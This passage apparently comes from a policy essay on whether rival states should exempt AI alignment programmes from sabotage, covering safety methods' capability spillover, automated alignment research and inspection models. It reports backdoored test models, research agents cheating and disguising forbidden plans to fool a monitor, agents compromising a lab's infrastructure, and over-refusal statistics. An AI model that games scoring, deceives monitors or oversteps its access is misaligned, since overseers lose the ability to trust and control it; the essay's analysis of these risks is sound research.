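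Dung and Mai point out another way that debate and iterated distillation and amplification could spill over later. Under both methods, as their inventors proposed them, a system would acquire its abilities and its alignment in the same process. A laboratory that fully adopted either one could not do the safety work without also building a more capable system. RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, by contrast, mostly bring out abilities that a model gained in pretraining.

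### Methods that remove, refuse or test

Removing hazardous knowledge is meant to make a model worse at particular subjects. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and their collaborators published a method for doing this, together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its internal activity changed when it read about dangerous subjects but stayed normal on other text. Its score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though scores in neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security fell further than this.

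Developers can also leave the dangerous text out of pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data. The models resisted learning the missing biology even after 10,000 steps of further training on it. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities and no general gain. The models were fairly small, but there is no obvious way that removing one kind of knowledge would speed up AI research.

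Refusal training can do more harm to a model's usefulness. XSTest, a 2023 test of exaggerated caution, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its standard safety instructions, flatly refused 38% of the harmless questions. Refusal training can also weaken a model's reasoning. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on safety examples. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31 percentage points when the examples were blunt refusals, and by about 7 when they included some reasoning.

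A developer can avoid that damage by putting a filter outside the model, which leaves the model's abilities intact. DeepSeek's service checks conversations for sensitive keywords and uses V3 to review the ones it flags. In the company's own tests on sensitive subjects, this cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%, making the service less useful.

Refusals may also have helped make OpenAI willing to release ChatGPT, but companies often use RLHF to train refusals, so that contribution is hard to separate from RLHF's.

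Deliberately misaligned test models have no direct use as products. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained one to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. As Dung and Mai note, standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Such research has no known effect on general ability, though a rival might worry that people could learn from it how to plant hidden behaviour in other countries' models.

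Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model has skills such as helping with a cyberattack or operating on its own. They don't change the model's weights, but model developers can also use a good test of a dangerous skill as a target for improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks severe risks, released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, partly to judge whether models could work autonomously. It contains 500 real programming problems that software developers checked by hand. Companies quickly adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 49.2% of the problems, admitted that this was not a huge improvement on V3, and promised to work on it in future versions.

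OpenAI's contribution was modest, because university researchers had built the original SWE-bench in 2023 without a safety motive and companies already wanted better coding models. Still, dangerous-capability evaluations aren't entirely free of spillover.

### Counting the cases

In the table below, "clear" means that companies use a method to make products better or cheaper, and published evidence connects this use to safety work. "Partial" means that people outside safety research have used the work to pursue capabilities, but its effect on products is small or uncertain. "None known" means that no gains in ability, ease of use or cost are known.

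| Method | Safety motive | Measured effect | Commercial use | Causal link | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Teach goals that are hard to write down | Much more useful answers, little new general ability | Standard in chatbots | Strong | Clear |
| AI feedback | Supervise AI with less human checking | Replaced human labels for harm | Claude, DeepSeek's models | Strong | Clear |
| Process supervision | Reward reasoning that people endorse | 78% on MATH, against 72% for outcome supervision | Undisclosed | Uncertain | Partial |
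| Induction-head research | Understand what models compute | Helped designers find a weakness in state-space models | Some hybrid models | Fairly weak | Partial |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Detect dangerous skills | No direct effect on the model | A standard coding benchmark | Fairly weak | Partial |
| Representation engineering | Read and alter internal concepts | 18-point gain on TruthfulQA | Little known | None shown | None known |
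| Debate | Help weak judges | Human judges' accuracy up from 60% to 88% | Little known | None shown | None known |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Supervise systems that outperform the supervisor | GPT-4 near GPT-3.5's level with a much weaker supervisor | Little known | None shown | None known |
| Knowledge removal | Prevent misuse | Loss of about 1 point on MMLU | As a safeguard | None shown | None known |
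| Refusal training | Prevent misuse | Loss of 7 to 31 points on reasoning in one study | As a safeguard | None shown | None known |
| Misaligned test models | Study hidden misbehaviour | No known gain | None | None shown | None known |

Two of the eleven methods (18%) clearly spilled over, and three more did so partially, for a total of five (45%). With so few cases, changing one verdict moves the share by nine percentage points, and another analyst could reasonably change several.

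The choice of cases matters just as much. *The case for a negative alignment tax* looked for safety methods that also help capabilities, and both established methods it offers (100%), RLHF and process supervision, spilled over at least partly. On Dung and Mai's list, two of seven methods (29%) are clear cases. An analyst who treats AI feedback as a version of RLHF would count one clear case in ten. Someone who considers process supervision a capability project from the start would drop it, leaving four of ten with at least partial spillover. Counting each misaligned test model as a separate method could make the share arbitrarily small.

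A simple count also gives debate, which has hardly been used outside research, the same weight as RLHF, which has changed products used by hundreds of millions of people. Of the four methods that leading developers now routinely apply to their own models (RLHF, AI feedback, refusal training and dangerous-capability evaluations), three have had at least partial spillover into capabilities. This is partly because companies are quickest to adopt methods that make them money.

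Some of the "none known" entries may change. RLHF was used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips five years before ChatGPT, and anyone drawing up this table in 2019 would have put it in the bottom half. Most of the evidence on the six methods now in the bottom half dates from 2023 or later.

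## Alignment research done by AI systems

People did the research behind all of the safety methods described so far, but some laboratories now want AI systems to do most alignment research. Of all safety work, this automated alignment research looks the most like an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors). A system that can run alignment experiments can probably run other AI experiments too, so a rival has to worry about what else the system could be used for, as well as whether a particular method, such as RLHF, would make models more useful.

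### From Superalignment to working agents

OpenAI made the idea famous in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

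The order of these steps matters to a rival because a laboratory following this plan must build a system that can do research at a human level before using it to work on alignment.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power, so a foreign government that relied on the pledge would have overestimated OpenAI's safety effort.

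Leike moved to Anthropic, where researchers have since built working versions of the idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that corrects failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, set agents to work on weak-to-strong generalization, where the supervisor is weaker than the model being trained, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic notes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its models already help to develop their successors, and asks whether they could give alignment researchers the same help.

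OpenAI now has a similar but broader goal. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," the company writes. A rival will notice that an automated safety or alignment researcher can also be an automated AI researcher.

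### Ten alignment failures

The most detailed test so far came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, through post-training. The behaviours were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) and exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking).

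Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents posted their results on a shared forum so that each could build on the others' work. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

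The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training covered:

Share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model starts at 0.4 on a test and reaches 0.7, it has closed 0.3 of the 0.6 gap to 1.0, or half. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. If the shares were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 0.08, or about 0.43, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. A share of zero on any test makes the score zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the others.

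Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

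Chen and colleagues also checked whether each method reduced capabilities, and rejected those that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A method that raised those scores would have passed. Passing is therefore no evidence against capability spillover, which is what a rival would want to know about. The scoring program already runs the tests, so checking for gains as well would take almost no extra work.

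### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

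The contest strongly favoured the agents, who could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it had scored. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

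The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at around 60–70%. The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably", adds "well-characterized" and describes the human methods as "one-shot".

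Two other results are more relevant to recursion. In 30 runs of each kind, agents that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. An agent also cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. On problems like these, a laboratory could greatly expand its research without hiring anyone.

### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

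In the main experiments, a frontier model corrected much smaller ones. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, one that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet had to address all ten failures together, and it could create training data but not invent new training methods.

Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

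Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the two had different purposes. Sonnet's task was to score well on ten failures, and the audit measured those same ten. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to alignment as a whole, and they didn't test whether the improvement would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

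A rival should still pay more attention to this experiment than to the rest of the study, because one of a company's models helped prepare a stronger one. Sonnet's job was to change the behavior of a model that people had already built, whereas in a recursion AI systems would also build the model.

### The same systems do general AI research

Claude also does much of Anthropic's ordinary AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. The scale runs from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work without people. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that none of the work it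 measured has reached level 5.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Even so, most of its automated research is evidently not alignment research.

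By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. People still decided what to work on, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Someone also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

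All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate its work, and OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, criticises an earlier Anthropic assessment for using a survey, since people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions like those in the survey. METR also thinks Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. If that happens, a red line at full autonomy would come too late.

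Nobody has a good way to convert such figures into research progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

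AI systems can do very well when given an exact definition of success. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its analysis. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they had saturated the test fifteen months later.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In their study a program scored every attempt, so the AI agents may have succeeded partly because they had clear tests to aim at.

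### What an outsider would see

An outsider would probably not see a programme like Chen and colleagues'. Their chip, an Nvidia H200, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in ordinary training, so a half-hour run uses at most 1.8 × 10^18. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval only above 10^22 operations, more than 5,000 times as many. Even a half-hour run for each of the study's 1,601 methods would total only about 3 × 10^21 operations, not counting the computing needed to run the agents.

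A programme to align frontier models would be much larger, and it would share data centres with capability research. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how little a rival could learn by watching those data centres. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much stricter limits. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply. Until 6 August, most of the computing power still used for reinforcement learning on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced class of model, went to testing safety and security improvements. On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions on Astra itself. The following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by a further 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly changed.

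Nobody has observed an intelligence recursion, so the comparison below is partly guesswork.

| Sign | Automated alignment programme | Intelligence recursion | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Anything from one chip to part of a large data centre | As many as the sponsor can get | Only if the programme is small |
| Agents | A few per problem so far, perhaps thousands later | Thousands, working day and night | Poorly |
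| Experiments | Many short training runs on an existing model, scored on safety tests | Trials of new designs and training methods, then large training runs | Well, for someone who can read the records |
| Resulting model | Similar abilities, different behaviour | A more capable successor that takes over the research | Well, for someone who can test both models |
| Staff | People choose the problems and review the results | People have little or no part in the research | Fairly well, for someone with access to the staff |

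From a distance, a rival can mostly see how much research AI systems are doing, but very little about its purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking figures such as capital's share of research spending. That share would rise as spending on chips replaced spending on salaries, whether the systems were working on alignment or capabilities. A spy inside the company might notice smaller signs. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. These changes would also happen with either kind of research.

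Inspectors with access to the records would do better, though they could not read them all. Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 reach a person. Foreign inspectors would also have to let software choose what they read and would need a reason to trust it.

### Why a rival might see a recursion

Little in Chen and colleagues' set-up is specific to safety apart from the tests and a few rules. The agents read papers, propose methods, write code, train models and learn from the scores. If someone replaced the deception tests with programming tests, the same agents would be doing capability research. Chen and colleagues have published the code, so others can adapt it.

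A serious attempt at a recursion would also include automated alignment research because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the AI systems involved would have to research their own safeguards. A sponsor that feared losing control of its project would especially want agents working on alignment. Finding such agents would therefore not reassure a rival that no recursion was under way.

MIRI's technical governance team goes further and calls reliance on automated alignment an irresponsible gamble. Scher and colleagues, of that team, don't think developers are on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. They want to halt capability advances before AI can automate AI research. A government that accepted this view could oppose an automated alignment programme even if it trusted the sponsor completely, because the programme would need the kind of AI that the halt is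 meant to prevent.

The research could also fail without anybody noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even without deliberate sabotage by the AI researchers, because important parts of alignment research involve vague tasks that people find hard to check. AI systems could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other AI systems detect, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the next model was safe. This matters most to a rival that fears loss of control, since false confidence could lead the sponsor to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

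### How narrow tasks and fixed models could keep the two apart

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents improved other models rather than themselves. They kept notes on what they had tried, but nothing they discovered went back into the weights of Opus 4.8, so the improvement was not recursive. The models they trained were small and far behind the frontier. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour, so most methods relied on the small model's own outputs. These methods probably changed how the model used its existing abilities more than they added new ones.

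Narrow tasks also make hidden errors less likely. Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues' warning by arguing that their own problems are comparatively safe to automate, because tests fixed in advance decide whether a method works. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly class making current AI systems follow instructions as a "tame" technical problem, with clear limits and a clear standard of success. They call steering a population of rapidly changing AI systems during a recursion a "wicked" problem, with no such standard.

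A programme limited to narrow tasks and fixed models would be quite different from a recursion, and an inspector could verify the difference. But its sponsor could drop those limits at any time. Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8 already went beyond small, outdated models, although people still set its task. The limits also leave out the hardest parts of alignment, which are the main reason for wanting an automated researcher. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

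Some people hope to start by giving AI systems narrow work and expand from there. The forum essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* recommends using AI systems for a huge amount of experimental work, such as testing oversight methods and ways to catch models that only pretend to be aligned. It says one benefit of this work is that it would help automate more alignment research. To a rival, this could look like the early stages of a recursion, even if every step was about safety.

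A sponsor's promise to keep to narrow tasks also depends on how its agents behave. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, these agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring itself.

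## Whether the record justifies refusing the exemption

To justify refusing a safety exemption, a government has to turn the history of a few methods into advice about programmes that mostly don't exist yet. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Past alignment methods are a fair guide to the programmes that would claim an exemption.
2. The capability gains that spill over from such programmes are large enough to threaten a rival.
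3. The rival can't tell beforehand which programmes will produce them.
4. The gains favour the state that runs the programme.
5. Refusing the exemption costs the rival less than tolerating the dangerous programmes that it would protect.

If all five premises are true, the rival should refuse the exemption. The argument fails without the fifth, which RLHF's history can't establish because no government has yet refused an exemption.

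### Whether past cases represent future programmes

Of the eleven safety methods counted earlier, two clearly spilled over into commercial capabilities and three more did so partially. The eleven were not chosen at random, and even a random sample that small would be compatible with a true share of clear cases anywhere from about 5% to 48% (95% confidence interval). The share is therefore only a rough guide, even to other methods from the same years.

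The programmes that would need an exemption also differ in scale from past alignment research. OpenAI's RLHF on GPT-3 took little computing power, and no rival would have thought of sabotaging it. Future claimants would carry out very large training runs or use thousands of AI agents.

There is some reason to expect less spillover in future. In 2022, companies had barely begun training language models to be useful, so a safety team could find a large commercial gain by accident. Companies now spend heavily on post-training for commercial reasons, so a safety team is less likely to find a large gain that everyone else has missed.

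But future alignment research may depend more heavily on advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this as an argument for building AI quickly, a policy they oppose. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to powerful ones, and researchers may need powerful systems to do some of the work. If so, the capability gain would have to come before the safety work rather than follow as a side effect.

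The record is therefore a reasonable guide to programmes that adjust existing models, but a poor one to automated alignment research. A rival has stronger reasons to distrust that research than the history of RLHF provides.

### Whether the spillover is large enough

ChatGPT is the biggest known case of alignment research advancing capabilities, and human feedback's contribution to it probably brought AI forward by a few weeks, or at most a few months. At the ordinary pace of research, a few weeks would hardly change the balance between two countries that are months apart, but the same few weeks might be decisive during an intelligence recursion.

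A rival also has to weigh the capability gain against the danger of acting to stop it. Refusing an exemption is meant to keep sabotage available, and sabotage can escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not go through with an attack even over nuclear weapons. No past alignment method has posed a comparable threat, so the gains on record do not justify the risk of escalation. The gain from a programme that gives its sponsor a working automated researcher could justify it.

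### Telling protection from threat

A state that arms for its own protection often frightens its neighbours, who arm in response and frighten it in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It almost disappears when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A line of forts can't cross a border, so a peaceful state can build one without alarming its neighbours much, whereas a state that buys mobile heavy artillery may be planning an attack. When both kinds of preparation look alike, peaceful states buy the same things as aggressive ones, so every state has reason to assume that a neighbour that arms is planning to attack.

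Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Military equipment is often hard to classify this way. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon counts as offensive depends on which end of it you are facing. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

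Similar difficulties arise with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. An analyst can ask whether the civilian and military versions look different or are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Warships are easy to tell apart from merchant ships by all of these tests. They have heavy guns and armour, and shipyards build them by a different process. Intelligence services could see well enough what each country was building, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors.

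Alignment programmes are hard to separate from capability research because they use the same chips, the same training methods and usually the same data centres. A sponsor may be able to convert an automated programme to capability work just by changing the tests its agents work on.

Inspections can make up for this if the host can safely let inspectors see what they need to see. The same plants can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs, yet many states accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspecting a civilian nuclear plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

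Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed over the same two issues. Many ordinary space systems could double as weapons, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

Inspectors who could see enough of a frontier laboratory to judge its alignment programme would probably also see valuable commercial and military secrets. In this respect, AI is more like satellites than nuclear reactors. Rival states do have difficulty recognising dangerous programmes, and this is the best-supported part of the case for refusing the exemption.

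### What the label "alignment" is worth

A rival would learn little by asking whether a programme is really for safety, because states have private information about their strength and intentions and often gain by misrepresenting it. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a study of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. He uses it to explain why German leaders in 1914 did not just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

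In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to seize, and the other decides whether to fight. Suppose the second state can first announce what it would fight for, without giving anything up. If some announcement would make the first state seize less, the second state will make that announcement whether or not it is true. The first state therefore learns nothing, and seizes as much as it would have without one. An announcement that requires giving something up can be more informative, and Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and signing an alliance.

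Calling a programme "alignment research" costs almost nothing. Here is an example with invented numbers. A rival believes that 40% of large programmes are covers, whose sponsors really want capabilities and use safety as a disguise. Covers claim the label "alignment" with a probability of 0.9, and sincere safety programmes do so with a probability of 0.95. Out of 1,000 programmes, 360 covers and 570 sincere programmes would therefore claim it:

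Chance that a labelled programme is a cover = 360 / (360 + 570) = 0.39

The label has lowered the rival's suspicion from 0.40 to 0.39.

Some sincere programmes are dangerous too. Suppose a fifth of them spill over badly enough to harm the rival as much as a cover would. That adds 114 of the 570:

Chance that a labelled programme is dangerous = (360 + 114) / 930 = 0.51

A fifth is close to the historical share of clear cases. It is still a harsh assumption, because even RLHF probably didn't do that much harm to any foreign government.

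Now suppose the rival asks to inspect every labelled programme. Covers have more to hide, so they accept with a probability of only 0.2, while sincere programmes accept with a probability of 0.8. That leaves 72 covers and 456 sincere programmes, of which about 91 will spill over badly:

Chance that a programme accepting inspection is a cover = 72 / 528 = 0.14

Chance that it is dangerous = (72 + 91) / 528 = 0.31

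The rival has learned this before any inspection begins. It has also learned that 72% of the programmes that declined are covers.

Whether 0.31 is low enough depends on what mistakes cost. Let the rival lose 3 units if it tolerates a dangerous programme and 2 units if it blocks a safe one. Refusal then pays when

3 × danger > 2 × (1 − danger)

which means whenever the danger is above 2/5, or 0.4. On the label alone, the rival expects to lose 1.53 units by exempting a programme and 0.98 by blocking it, so it should refuse. Once a programme has accepted inspection, exempting it costs 0.93 and blocking it costs 1.38, so the rival should grant the exemption.

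If the rival blocked only half of the programmes it refused, chosen without regard to their danger, less would be at stake but the threshold would still be 0.4.

A rival can infer something about a sponsor's motives from its acceptance, but nothing about whether a sincere method will spill over into capabilities. Of the 163 dangerous cases that remain after acceptance, 91 come from sincere programmes. Fearon's analysis is about information that one side has and the other lacks, but a sincere sponsor often doesn't know what its method will add to capabilities either, as was true of Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

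### Changing the numbers

The table changes one input at a time. "Refuse" in the last column means that agreeing to inspection isn't enough by itself, though the inspectors' findings might still change the answer.

| Change to the example | Danger on the label alone | Danger after agreeing to inspection | What the rival should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.31 | Exempt programmes that accept inspection |
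| Only 10% of programmes are covers | 0.28 | 0.22 | Exempt on the label alone |
| 70% of programmes are covers | 0.75 | 0.48 | Refuse |
| No sincere programme spills over badly | 0.39 | 0.14 | Exempt on the label alone, but only just |
| 45% of sincere programmes spill over badly | 0.66 | 0.53 | Refuse |
| Covers accept inspection half the time | 0.51 | 0.43 | Refuse |
| Tolerating a dangerous programme costs 10 units | 0.51 | 0.31 | Refuse, because the threshold falls to 0.17 |

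The rival's opinion of the sponsor matters more here than the history of alignment research. A rival that was sure no programme was a cover for a bid for dominance would refuse the exemption only if more than 40% of sincere programmes led to serious capability gains. Clear cases make up 18% of the record. The share reaches 45% only if partial cases are included, such as a safety team's coding benchmark, and these did far less harm than a disguised bid for dominance would. Under the losses assumed here, the record can't justify refusal by itself.

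Past spillover can still lead an already suspicious rival to refuse. If 40% of programmes are covers, suspicion based on the label alone is 0.39, just under the threshold, and a harmful spillover rate of only about 2% is enough to make refusal the better choice. Past spillover therefore gives such a government a sound reason not to accept the label as sufficient proof.

Inspection helps less if projects that use safety research as cover for capability work learn to accept it. A sponsor might well agree to inspection if it expected inspectors to see very little. Once more than about 42% of cover projects accept inspection, the rival should stop treating acceptance as sufficient grounds for an exemption.

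The last row gives the strongest case for refusal. If wrongly granting the exemption could make a country lose its independence, a threshold of 0.17 is not absurd. The rival would then refuse even a sponsor it knew to be honest, because a fifth of sincere programmes spill over badly, which is above the threshold. But a government that counts harms this large has to count them for both kinds of mistake. If blocking a safe programme could contribute to a superintelligence escaping control, that mistake might also do 10 units of harm, and the threshold would go back up to 0.5.

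### Who gains from published research

A government that mainly fears falling behind should worry about gains the sponsor can keep to itself. OpenAI published its work on RLHF, though, and Chinese companies adopted it. Baidu listed RLHF among the techniques behind Ernie Bot when it presented the chatbot in March 2023, a year after OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Alibaba's technical report on its first Qwen models, from September 2023, describes training a reward model on human preferences and then using PPO, as OpenAI had. DeepSeek later adopted AI feedback and credited Anthropic's method.

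Ideas have travelled from China to the United States too. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. A year later the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used the algorithm to train its model Tülu 3.1.

Suppose a published method is worth two months of ordinary progress, and a rival takes six months to copy it. The sponsor's lead grows by two months until the rival catches up on the method, then returns to what it was. Both countries end up two months further along than they would have been, which matters mainly to a government that fears losing control of AI.

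Countries don't benefit equally from a published method. A country with more chips can get more out of it, and much of the money that followed ChatGPT went to American companies. A country that copies a method, however, doesn't have to pay for the experiments that failed. RLHF probably benefited the United States more than China, but largely because of OpenAI's product and American capital, and much less because of exclusive knowledge of the method.

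Rivals may find future spillover harder to copy, because the leading companies now publish little about how they train their best models. An automated alignment researcher would also give its owner an advantage that rivals could not get from published papers. Chen and colleagues published their code, but a rival would still need a model as capable as Opus 4.8 to get the same results. The premise that spillover favours the sponsor is therefore weak for the open research of the past but plausible for secret or automated programmes.

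### Alignment that works

The objection that successful alignment would make a bid for dominance safer doesn't depend on spillover. A state can't make much use of a superintelligence it can't control, and alignment would turn an unpredictable danger into a weapon the state could direct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, develop this argument for AGI, which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually every kind of mental work. A misaligned AGI may take power for itself, while an aligned one serves some group of people, who could use it to dominate everyone else. Deliberate large-scale misuse would be very hard without at least partial alignment, because nobody could rely on the system to carry out a long plan.

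Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this follows from the definition of alignment. A system aligned with everybody's interests would leave no one out to be dominated, but in practice its developers can retrain it. They point out that a little further fine-tuning can undo the safety training of current models, and that a government could force developers to do it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A foreign government therefore has little reason to be reassured by a model that refuses to help with weapons, because the model's owner could remove the refusals and keep it obedient.

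Some kinds of alignment should worry a rival more than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if its goals match its owner's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals change as the owner's do. A statically aligned system built by a peaceful government might resist a more aggressive successor, whereas a dynamically aligned one would obey the successor too. Safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside, but this also lets people redirect them to other ends. Work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, is less directly connected with misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their overall conclusion as speculative, since it rests on a few current techniques and a kind of AI that nobody has built.

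Alignment could make a bid for dominance safer for the state attempting it by removing the danger from that state's own AI. Germany's western fortifications in the 1930s are a similar case. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once they were finished, the countries of Central Europe would see that France couldn't enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. The fortifications were defensive, but they would make it safer for Germany to threaten countries to the east.

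In another example with invented numbers, a state without a major alignment programme has a 20% chance of attempting superintelligence and loses control in half of its attempts. With the programme, it feels safer, so the chance of an attempt rises to 50%, but it loses control in only one attempt in ten.

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| The state loses control of a superintelligence | 10% | 5% |
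| The state controls a superintelligence | 10% | 45% |
| No attempt | 80% | 50% |

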